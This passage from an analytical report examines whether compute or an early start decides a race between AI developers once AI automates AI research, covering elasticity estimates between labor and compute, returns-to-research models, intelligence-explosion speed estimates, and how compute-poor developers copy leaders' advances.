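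The ratio looks wrong for 2024, because Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. The error would not matter if the actual ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside these companies knows whether it did.

Most of Whitfill and Wu's checks gave similar results. Using DeepMind alone, which has the best wage data, they got 2.30 and −0.01. Leaving out 2024, when AI may have begun to help with the research, gave 2.64 and −0.13. When they calculated compute prices differently, however, the first estimate dropped to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, which again implies a ceiling, at about 325 times today's pace if the weights are equal. The standard error is about 0.1, so the data cannot show whether there is a ceiling.

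They also acknowledge that the headcounts include product and operations staff, that the mix of chips at each company is partly guesswork, and that the model treats all researchers as equally good. Wages and compute per employee could also rise together without either input replacing the other, if better research methods made staff more valuable and helped them use more compute.

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called these findings inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also argue that the existing data are less reliable than most people realize. The best test would be for a developer to give its teams random amounts of labor and experimental compute. This would be expensive, though using AI labor instead of human labor would lower the cost. A developer could also ask its managers how much more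 progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still. No company has published such a test. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, still describes the available estimates as ranging from labor and compute being perfect complements to their being substitutes.

### Davidson's case against the bottleneck

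Davidson thinks factories are a poor guide to AI research and that the real limit is looser than economists' figures imply. Part of his argument is that studies of other industries typically observe the ratio of labor to capital changing by a factor of about two, whereas full automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range. This criticism is fair but doesn't favor either side, because the limit could also be tighter than the formula predicts, and Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58 requires the same extrapolation.

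Elasticities also tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that a company with a sudden surplus of workers cannot use them well at first, but eventually invents a production process that suits its larger workforce. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize their own work in days or weeks. That may be too optimistic if finding better ways to do research also requires experiments, because faster thinking would then shorten only part of the adjustment.

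Another objection is that the usual estimates measure the effect of adding workers, while automated research could also bring smarter and faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone were as good as the top employee instead of the median one, though eight guesses are weak evidence. The formula also counts better researchers as more labor, which brings research closer to the ceiling without raising it. The objection therefore works only if smarter researchers can do something that more researchers cannot, such as getting more information out of each experiment.

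Davidson gives more weight to the fact that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper, so neither input is really fixed.

One reply is that experiments have to grow with the models they are meant to improve. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms do not help with this, because they make research runs and frontier training runs more efficient in the same proportion. A developer's chips are therefore still enough for only the same number of near-frontier experiments.

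Davidson replies that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the previous ten years. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute in that time, so the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments, yet progress did not slow.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, has a good response. An experiment on a few hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips is small next to the training run for GPT-4, but enormous by the standards of a few years earlier. Mid-sized experiments like this may be large enough to show which ideas are worth pursuing. Developers may never have run short of useful experiments in the period Davidson describes, because their total compute kept growing, which it would not do in a software-driven intelligence explosion.

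Davidson also considers a maximum speed-up below 10x implausible and has doubts about anything below 30x. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labor, such as stopping unpromising experiments early, designing better ones and optimizing every part of the process. A washing machine factory has far less room for improvements of this kind. But nobody has observed the maximum, and Davidson accepts that a skeptic could simply say it is low.

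His last objection is that the CES formula describes a process that stops when any one input runs out. AI research may have several ways to produce better systems, including small experiments, better data and better software around the model, and progress can continue if just one of them doesn't need more compute. But the methods that need little compute may not improve AI systems much. If small experiments yield small gains, a large number of AI researchers will soon run out of such methods to try.

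Davidson guesses that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. He says the exact value makes little difference until AI has multiplied research labor by more than about a thousand. But it matters more in a race than it may for whether an intelligence explosion could begin. With a thousand times the labor and equal weights, research is 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times as fast at ρ = 0. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that developers could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

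### Three imaginary companies

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 online essay, addresses the same problem without a formula. It describes three companies, each with total research compute equal to 10 million H100 chips running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
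| Their quality | median at a frontier AI company | typical of a frontier AI company that expanded quickly | level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp represents a developer whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of working time in one calendar year. SlowCorp has many chips but hardly any time to think about how to use them.

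Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve much less than NormalCorp. The essay guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's total progress. If losing labor slows progress that much, gaining labor should speed it up by a similar factor, so AutomatedCorp should be at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and the essay's best guess is 20. Someone who thinks that SlowCorp would be much slower but AutomatedCorp only a little faster has to explain why today's balance of labor and compute happens to be the point where extra labor stops helping much.

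The CES formula offers one explanation. Counting only people and time, SlowCorp has 250 times less labor than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times more. With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, SlowCorp does 33 times less research, while AutomatedCorp does only 12 times more. When complementary inputs start in balance, a shortage of one lowers output by more than a surplus raises it. The essay's example is wheat, which needs both land and water. A farm with 100 times less water would grow far less wheat, but 100 times more water would not increase the harvest much.

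The essay plays this down because compute for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, apparently without reaching a point where more of it stopped helping. One commenter called this argument a strawman, because people who believe in a bottleneck usually mean near-frontier experiments, and the number of those did not increase. If researchers had never been allowed to run anything larger than AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the boom in 2012, extra compute might well have stopped being useful because there were too few people to plan experiments.

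A different objection weakens the intuition about SlowCorp. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s per researcher, and no researcher today would know what to do with that many. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have automated far more of its experiments and designed training runs that finish in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but the commenter who raised this objection found it impossible to guess how much slower. Without that guess, the comparison can't be extended to AutomatedCorp.

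The essay's range of 10 to 20 times corresponds to a ρ of about −0.24 to −0.12 if one again counts only people and time. This overlaps with Davidson's range, but both ranges depend on personal judgment, so the agreement is not strong evidence.

Commenters also discussed how AutomatedCorp could avoid the shortage of large experiments by aiming for a smaller model, trained with roughly 10^25 operations, and testing its ideas at close to full size. It would then train with perhaps a thousandth of the compute it could otherwise use, a loss equivalent to a bit more than four years of algorithmic progress at the usual rate. If research became 20 times as fast, it could soon make up that loss. But some discoveries may require models above a certain size. Endless experiments on models as small as GPT-2 might never have produced today's reasoning models, because GPT-2 was too weak to show whether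 the methods worked.

### Whether small experiments predict large results

This question comes up in nearly all of the arguments above. Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab divided past algorithmic advances into compute-independent ones, which help models of every size, and compute-dependent ones, which help only when a developer has a lot of compute. Compute-dependent advances may have no effect on small models or even make them worse.

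The team tested several advances on a reduced version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Three of these advances, all compute-independent, together gave the same result with about 3.5 times less compute. Josephson contrasts this with the transformer, which gives a gain of 10 to 50 times or more at large scale. He estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain from algorithms. This is a rough judgment, because the team classified the advances largely from published work and did not test each one at several sizes.

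Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran tests at several sizes. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then removed modern components from a small transformer to measure each one's contribution, and found a combined efficiency gain of less than 10 times. Adding published estimates for everything they could not test still brought the total to less than 100 times.

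To find the rest, they compared transformers with LSTMs, the type of language model that transformers replaced. They trained models of increasing size and measured how much compute each type needed to reach a given score. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at an easy target and 29 times at a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain in efficiency from the move to early transformers alone.

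A second change, in how developers divide compute between larger models and more training data, multiplies the gain by another 3.7. Because gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms, and on that scale the two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain they could reconstruct. Everything else they examined gave the same modest benefit at every size.

The study extrapolates very far from its largest model, which had only 29 million parameters, so the result for 2023 is sensitive to small errors in the slope. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000. The study stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning and reasoning models became central to progress, so it may be a poor guide to the improvements developers are looking for now.

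It also matters whether an advance can be discovered only at large scale or is just more useful there. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was much greater at large scale, but it was clear even in the smallest comparison. Gundlach and colleagues trained tiny models and could see the advantage growing with scale, which supports Davidson's belief that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. But they were working in hindsight, so they already knew which designs to compare and roughly how to tune them.

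The change in how developers divide compute between model size and data is a counterexample. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models and relatively little into more data. This was wrong partly because their experiments were too small. The advice worked reasonably well at the sizes they had tested but wasted more and more compute at larger sizes, and larger experiments corrected it in 2022. Automated researchers limited to small experiments could make the same kind of mistake very quickly.

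These results also weaken the argument Davidson draws from the past decade. Algorithmic progress continued while near-frontier experiments became scarcer, but the compute used for notable models was growing about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the measured progress came from using a few important ideas at ever larger scale. If the stock of chips stayed fixed, that source of progress would run out, and we cannot tell from the historical record how much progress would remain.

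### What this means for A and B

If experiments are the bottleneck, the maximum pace of research is proportional to experimental compute. Suppose developer A has twice as much as developer B. If B's maximum is 32 times its current pace, A's is 64 times B's current pace, and B cannot raise its maximum by adding AI researchers. The difference is smaller if parallel projects often duplicate each other's work. In Whitfill and Wu's fuller model, the pace of progress depends on research effort raised to a power that may be less than 1. With a power of one half, doubling the effort increases the pace only about 1.4 times.

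Even if labor can replace experiments, B is still at a disadvantage, because AI researchers run on chips too. Once both developers have fully automated their research and divide their chips in the same way, A has twice as much of both inputs and therefore twice the research effort, whatever the elasticity is.

The elasticity decides how much B can do about it. Suppose A can run 2,000 units of AI labor alongside 2 units of experimental compute. B has 1 unit of experimental compute and finds a way to run AI researchers ten times as cheaply as A does, so it has 10,000 units of labor. With equal weights, the CES formula gives these amounts of research effort:

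| Elasticity | A, with twice the chips | B, with cheaper AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 21 | 15 |
| 1 | 63 | 100 |
| 2.58 | about 660 | about 3,250 |

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates are at opposite ends of this table. Under one, B gains nothing from having researchers that take less compute to run, while under the other, they give B five times A's research effort. With Davidson's range of ρ, which corresponds to elasticities from 0.83 to 1, either developer could be ahead.

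The benefit of an early start depends less on the elasticity. Suppose B automates first and gets a thousand times its previous labor, while A still relies on people and has only its twofold advantage in experimental compute. At an elasticity of 0.83, B's pace rises to 10 and A's is about 1.4. B therefore gains ground quickly until A automates, even though B will eventually hit a lower ceiling. Automating first does almost nothing for B only when the elasticity is close to zero.

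Before full automation, a shortage of human researchers can also limit research. Tadepalli models research as a set of tasks, some of which only humans can do, and leaves out experimental compute. At his baseline elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61, even unlimited AI labor speeds up research by at most 6 times if AI can do half of the tasks, and by about 370 times if it can do 90% of them. This ceiling rises with the number of human researchers and does not depend on chips, so B could still compete by hiring well while some tasks still require humans.

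Scale-dependent algorithms give A a further advantage that is not in the CES formula. A can test ideas at sizes where their benefits become visible. Even if B copied such a method the day A discovered it, B might gain less from it because B lacks the compute for the training run that would make the method most valuable.

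## How far a compute advantage carries when AI improves AI

The CES formula gives the pace of research at one moment, for a fixed number of researchers and chips. When AI systems do the research, their successes change those numbers. A developer that halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher can run twice as many on the same chips, and all of them can look for the next improvement. A modest compute advantage might then grow into a very large lead or stay modest, depending on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

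Several recent papers apply economists' standard model of growth from ideas to AI. These papers use A for algorithmic efficiency, so "the larger developer" below means developer A and "the smaller developer" means developer B. K now stands for all the compute a developer uses for research.

### A model of research that speeds itself up

Under full automation, research effort is A × K, because the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to both.

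This workforce could be very large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in attempts lasting up to eight hours, roughly a working day. At that rate, the chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's systems.

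More effort does not bring proportionally more progress, because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work and the easiest ideas go first. The model has one parameter for each problem:

dA/dt = (A × K)^λ × A^(1 − β)

The left side is the speed at which efficiency improves. λ (lambda) is the return to effort at one time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed, and if λ is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the speed by about half. β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then each time efficiency doubles, the same effort produces about 30% less percentage growth than before. Collecting the terms gives

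dA/dt = K^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

and dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, K^λ × A^(λ − β). Better software supplies more researchers, which raises growth through λ, but it also means that more of the easy ideas are gone, which lowers growth through β. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. If r is above 1, research on a fixed stock of chips keeps speeding up. If r is exactly 1, it continues at a constant percentage rate, and if r is below 1, it slows down.

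In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) derives the same equation and points out that it doesn't really describe an explosion of intelligence. The AI researchers in it take less compute to run and become more numerous, but they don't get smarter. He treats the result as something of a lower bound, because a developer could also spend effort on making them smarter. Chan and colleagues extend the model to smarter researchers by assuming that a gain in training efficiency has the same effect as a proportional increase in the number of researchers. They admit this is questionable, because a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

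### What fewer chips cost in time

The following calculation is original to this report. It assumes that the two developers start with the same software, their compute stays fixed, neither copies the other, and λ is 0.6.

If the smaller developer has k times less compute, it needs k^λ times as long to reach any given level of efficiency, whatever the value of r. If the larger developer reaches a target in 12 months, the smaller one reaches it in about 18 months with half the compute, or about 48 months with a tenth.

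These times depend heavily on λ, which nobody knows well. If λ were 0.3, the smaller developer would need about 15 months with half the compute and two years with a tenth. If λ were 1, it would need two years with half the compute and ten years with a tenth. Chan and colleagues use 1.40, an average taken from historical data, and at that value a developer with a tenth of the compute would need 25 years. But a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, and economists usually rule this out because researchers duplicate each other's work. Research effort and compute have also grown together, so some of the progress attributed to researchers in the historical estimate may have come from more chips.

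A six-month delay matters much more in some cases than in others. The table shows how far a developer with half the compute has got by the time the larger developer reaches its target of a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency.

| r | Smaller developer's gain after 12 months | Larger developer's software lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 190-fold | 5 times |
| 1.0 | 95-fold | 10 times |
| 1.2 | 54-fold | 18 times |
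| 1.5 | 30-fold | 33 times |

In every row, the smaller developer is about six months late. When research is accelerating, most of the progress comes in the last few months, so a six-month delay means having much worse software. Ord similarly warns, without giving numbers, that self-improving AI would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

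The table slightly understates the larger developer's advantage, because that developer also has twice the compute for its final training runs. To train an equally good model, the smaller developer needs software twice as efficient as its rival's. At r = 1.2, getting there takes the smaller developer about 19 months instead of 18.

### How big a head start has to be

Now suppose the smaller developer automates first, so that it already has better software when the larger developer automates too. Its lead lasts only if its software improves at least as fast, in percentage terms, as its rival's. When r is above 1, better software raises the growth rate, and a big enough software lead can make up for the missing chips. The two growth rates are equal when the smaller developer's software is better by a factor of

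k^(r/(r − 1))

A developer with half its rival's compute needs software 8 times as efficient as the rival's to keep its software lead if r is 1.5, and 64 times as efficient if r is 1.2. With a tenth of the compute, it needs software 1,000 times as efficient if r is 1.5, and a million times as efficient if r is 1.2. If its lead is larger than the required one, the lead keeps growing, and if it is smaller, the lead eventually disappears.

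At a normal pace of threefold a year, an 8-fold lead is about 1.9 years of progress and a 64-fold lead about 3.8 years. Both are longer than the current gap between the leading companies, which are within about a year of each other. But progress after automation would be faster than normal, so a developer could build up such a lead in much less calendar time.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate how much faster software would progress when a developer first replaces every researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Their median estimate is 8 times the pace of 2020–2024, with a range from 2 to 32. They based it partly on surveys of AI researchers and partly on guesses about what so many AI systems could do.

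If the smaller developer moves at eight times the normal pace and its rival at the normal pace, it gains seven years of progress on its rival every year. It then needs a head start of about three months to build an 8-fold lead and about six and a half months to build a 64-fold one. With a tenth of the compute, it needs 11 months at r = 1.5 and nearly two years at r = 1.2. A half-year head start might therefore beat a twofold compute advantage but probably not a tenfold one. The calculation favors the smaller developer in one respect, because its rival would probably have partly automated its own research by then.

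If r is 1, both developers improve at constant percentage rates, and the larger developer's rate is 1.5 times as high, so the larger developer eventually overtakes the smaller one however far behind it starts.

When r is below 1, early leads also disappear, and the ratio between the two developers' software settles at k^(r/(1 − r)) in favor of the larger one, where k is the ratio of their compute. With half the compute, the smaller developer's software ends up 16 times worse if r is 0.8, but only 2 times worse if r is 0.5. Reaching that ratio can take a long time. If the smaller developer starts with an 8-fold lead and r is 0.8, the larger one has to improve its own software about 130-fold to catch up. A developer could earn a lot of money or do a lot of damage before then.

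This resolves part of the disagreement between people who think compute decides the race and people who think timing does. A strong feedback loop makes an early start more valuable, because a lead in software can make up for having fewer chips. A loop that only just sustains itself makes an early start less valuable, because it runs long enough for the compute advantage to build up but gives the early starter too little extra speed to get out of reach.

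### What the simple model leaves out

If the smaller developer can copy everything its rival had done up to three months ago, it is never more than three months behind, whether it has half the compute or a tenth. Its software may still be far behind. In the example with r = 1.2, it would have improved its software about 110-fold when its rival reached 1,000-fold, compared with 54-fold without copying.

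Experiments make it harder for better software to replace compute. Davidson and Houlden add experimental compute to the model as a second input, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, and hold it fixed. In a race between two developers, more compute supports both more AI researchers and more experiments, while better software adds only researchers. If the two inputs have equal weight, the required software lead is squared, so a developer with half its rival's compute and r = 1.2 needs a lead of about 4,100-fold instead of 64-fold. If Davidson is right that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, the required lead falls back toward 64-fold.

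If AI researchers cannot replace experiments at all, there is no feedback loop. Software progress slows for both developers, and early leads fade whatever the value of λ/β.

The formula also simplifies by holding r constant. In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, r falls by a fixed amount each time software doubles in efficiency, and reaches zero when software is as good as it can get. They guess that this limit is between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the first fully automated system. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 10 orders of magnitude away, r drops below 1 after an improvement of less than 50-fold. The smaller developer's progress would then stop accelerating before it reached the 64-fold lead that could protect it. This makes permanent leads for early starters less likely than the formula implies, though research would still be much faster than before automation.

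Ord identifies a different limit. An AI system has to exist before it can help build the next one, so improvement happens in steps, and Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. In the equation above, progress becomes infinitely fast at a finite date whenever r is above 1. Ord proves that this cannot happen if the generation time has a minimum, however large the improvement from each step. Training time is an obvious candidate for such a minimum, because a training run can currently take three months or more.

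He thinks the most plausible course is a period of rising growth rates while AI systems replace slow human work, then very fast but steady exponential growth, and finally a plateau. The formula for head starts applies best to the first period. Once both developers have reached the shortest possible generation time, neither the smaller developer's better software nor its rival's extra chips can shorten the cycle further. The race would then depend on how much each developer improves its models per cycle, and a developer that is one cycle ahead might keep that lead for a long time.

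### Estimates of r

There is no data on fully automated research, so researchers estimate r from historical data. If software efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. Tadepalli, for example, estimates that efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is about 1.07.

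The best-known estimates come from Ho and Whitfill. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, and got central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. For these estimates, Chan and colleagues report 90% credible intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and, for language models, 1.07 to 3.21. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

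Tadepalli collects other estimates, including one by Erdil and colleagues based on chess programs. The last column of the table shows what the head-start formula gives for each central value.

| Source | Based on | Central r | Range | Software lead that offsets half the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | about 4-fold |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | about 29-fold |
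| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 64-fold |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | about 40,000-fold |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | no lead lasts |

Fairly small differences in r greatly change the lead a smaller developer needs to win. It needs a bit more than a year of normal progress at r = 1.89, but almost ten years at r = 1.07, where the developer with more compute would almost always win. Every estimate of r except the one for language models has a range that includes values both above and below 1.

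There is also reason to doubt the central values. Chan and colleagues point out that r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips than the data suggest if some past progress, such as the transformer, depended on ever larger training runs.

Counting authors is also a crude measure of research effort. A narrow definition of the field misses people in neighboring fields whose ideas helped, and a wide one includes people who contributed nothing. Either mistake matters unless the people left out or wrongly included grew in number at the same rate as everyone else, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

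Some errors could go the other way. Most estimates cover only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and leave out gains from later training or from giving models better tools. They are also based on training efficiency, although the number of AI researchers a developer can run depends directly on inference efficiency. Nobody knows whether the returns are similar for both.

### How fast an intelligence explosion might be

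Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central values, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and work out what would happen after full automation. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of efficiency makes growth about 1.31 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is one recent estimate of the current pace, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress is then more than ten times as fast as today, so what would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

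This result depends on λ as well as r. If λ is 0.6 and r stays the same, β is 0.43 and growth speeds up much less with each doubling. The same calculation then requires 20 doublings, which take about three years. The calculation may also overstate the time, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump when AI systems first take over the work. With an eightfold jump at the start, research would be close to ten times as fast almost immediately, even if r were too low to keep it accelerating.

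The paper has 22 authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Davidson. They say there is a coherent path to an intelligence explosion that fits the existing evidence, which they describe as preliminary and sometimes mixed, but they do not give a probability. They expect AI systems to automate most, and possibly all, AI R&D within a few years, and they mention a tentative extrapolation in which AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. They leave open whether a shortage of compute for experiments would stop the acceleration.

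Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that, after full automation, software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years. A year of AI progress here includes the usual growth in compute, so three years of it equals about six years of software progress. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

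### Whether the loop sustains itself today

The discussion so far concerns fully automated research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already improves itself enough for its progress to accelerate while people still do part of the work and the number of staff and chips stays fixed. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

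The calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort each triple every year, which makes r equal to 1. A comparison of models trained with different amounts of compute suggests that tripling efficiency raises the ECI by about 7 points. For efficiency to triple again without more people or chips, those 7 points would have to triple research effort, with each point raising it by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the condition would be met if Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

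The actual gain seems to be smaller than the threshold. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey Anthropic's staff typically reported a fourfold productivity gain. That is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same period.

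The 9% is probably too high as an average for those models. Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and total research effort increases less than staff speed does, because research also needs compute. The survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points measure the improvement to a different model. If staff labor sped up by 1.55 times, as Redwood Research guesses, the gain would be only about 3% per point.

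The 15% threshold is no more certain. It falls as r rises, and Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of r for language models, 1.89, would lower it to about 8%. The loop would then just about sustain itself at 9% per point. The comparison is imperfect because Ho and Whitfill count only labor as research effort, while Cunningham and colleagues also count compute. But Cunningham and colleagues also list a recent estimate that efficiency has been growing tenfold a year across all stages of training, which would put the threshold at about 7%.

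Other evidence would raise the threshold. The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding inference has risen 100-fold, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If so, each unit of effort produces less progress than the calculation assumes. Correcting for this would require figures on how companies divide R&D spending among people, experiments and AI researchers, which Cunningham and colleagues put near the top of the data they would like companies to release.

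An average since early 2025 is also a poor guide to the most recent models. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the gain per point has been rising and could pass 15% even if the average is still below it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining loop soon. The faster benchmark progress that METR found at Anthropic could reflect a strengthening loop, or a one-time gain from coding agents combined with more chips.

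With the loop below the threshold, one developer's software lead over the other doesn't yet widen on its own. A developer that gets a better coding agent three months before its rival works faster for those three months, and then the rival gets a similar boost. Without more staff or chips, both developers would slow down over time. In practice, they keep adding both, and revenue from better models helps pay for more chips. The calculation leaves out this slower feedback loop.

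#### Short bursts of progress

Even a loop that passes the threshold may later fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI is good at improving one part of the training process but not another. Suppose a model's total cost is the sum of two parts, and AI makes only the second part cheaper. Progress is fast at first, but once the second part costs almost nothing, further improvements to it barely lower the total. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs on the chips already uses half of their theoretical capacity, AI research can make it at most twice as fast.

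AI will probably bring the largest gains where it can check its own results with little compute, such as in making inference more efficient, and smaller gains in designing new model architectures, where checking takes much more. If so, the developer that automates first would get a burst of progress and a limited lead. Its rival could have the same burst later and make up most of the difference, unless the first developer had used the time to make progress on the work that is hard for AI.

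The feedback loop also requires only the narrow set of abilities that help find better algorithms. An AI system could become extremely good at these without improving much at other work, especially work where training data are scarce or results are hard to verify. A developer could therefore be the first to automate AI research and still not have the best product for lawyers or biologists.

#### Cheaper AI researchers and more capable ones

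Tadepalli's task model separates two kinds of improvement that are usually combined in r. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit how fast research can go. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks, and the total supply of AI labor does not grow. Research accelerates indefinitely only if the returns to effort are above 1 for both, and the lower return determines how strongly it accelerates.

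He measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test suite, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives returns of 3.45 for capability, far above the threshold. The figure depends on whether research at AI companies has a similar mix of short and long tasks to METR's test suite, which is hard to verify.

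The table gives returns of 1.07 for efficiency. The estimates behind that figure range from 0.09 to 1.17 on the logarithmic scale, more than a tenfold difference. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different combinations of inputs, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain and he chose their ranges to span the published evidence. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. Learning its true rate of progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together.

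This matters for the race because, in his model, doubling a developer's chips increases its supply of AI labor as much as halving the compute each AI researcher needs. If efficiency is the main limit, the larger developer can ease it by using its extra chips to run more AI researchers. Running more of them helps less if capability is the main limit, because both developers are still waiting for AI to learn the tasks that humans do.

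In the median simulation, the lower of the two returns is 0.99. Tadepalli notes that the data aren't good enough to meaningfully distinguish this from 1.07. In the two-developer calculation, the smaller developer would eventually lose its early lead at 0.99, and at 1.07 it would keep that lead only if it were enormous. Including experimental compute in the model would probably make the smaller developer's position even worse.

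## Whether the leader can keep its advances from rivals

Most of the calculations above assume that each developer must find every improvement itself. But developers hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and use each other's models. A developer with few chips may get much of its progress this way, and the question is whether it can get enough to remain competitive.

Epoch AI looked at whether "compute-poor" developers, those with about a tenth of the compute of the frontier companies, can catch up. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A compute-poor developer can try to invent better methods faster than its larger rivals, copy their methods, or train on the outputs of their models. With any of these approaches, it catches up only if it gains much more than the larger developers do.

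### Inventing better methods

A shortage of chips pushes a developer to use them efficiently. DeepSeek, for example, developed a model design that needs less memory to run and a reinforcement learning method that takes less compute. Developers with less compute can also take more risks. If an unproven design fails, a developer whose training runs are ten times as large loses ten times as much compute, so the frontier companies have more reason to stick to methods that work.

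Larger developers have the advantage in most other respects. They can test more ideas and pay more for researchers. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek, or about twice as much at the American companies after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google also produced many of the most important advances, including modern transformer-based language models and reasoning models. These discoveries may not have required a lot of compute, since the two companies also employed many of the best researchers. But a developer with less compute usually has less money for salaries too, so it is at a disadvantage either way.

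Epoch AI therefore thinks the larger developers probably innovate faster, which leaves followers to rely mainly on copying and distillation.

### Copying what the leader has found

Methods leak through staff and publications. Even the news that something is possible can help rivals, because they then know that trying it is likely to succeed.

Within about seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team without much hardware had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The team knew AlphaFold 2's general design but not its exact architecture or training methods, which DeepMind published on the same day that RoseTTAFold came out. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2.

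Reasoning models spread even faster. After OpenAI released the first one, o1, in 2024, several developers followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 used about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is a guess. Epoch also reports hearing that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If so, one of the fastest companies to copy it had plenty of chips. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its head start was longer than these intervals.

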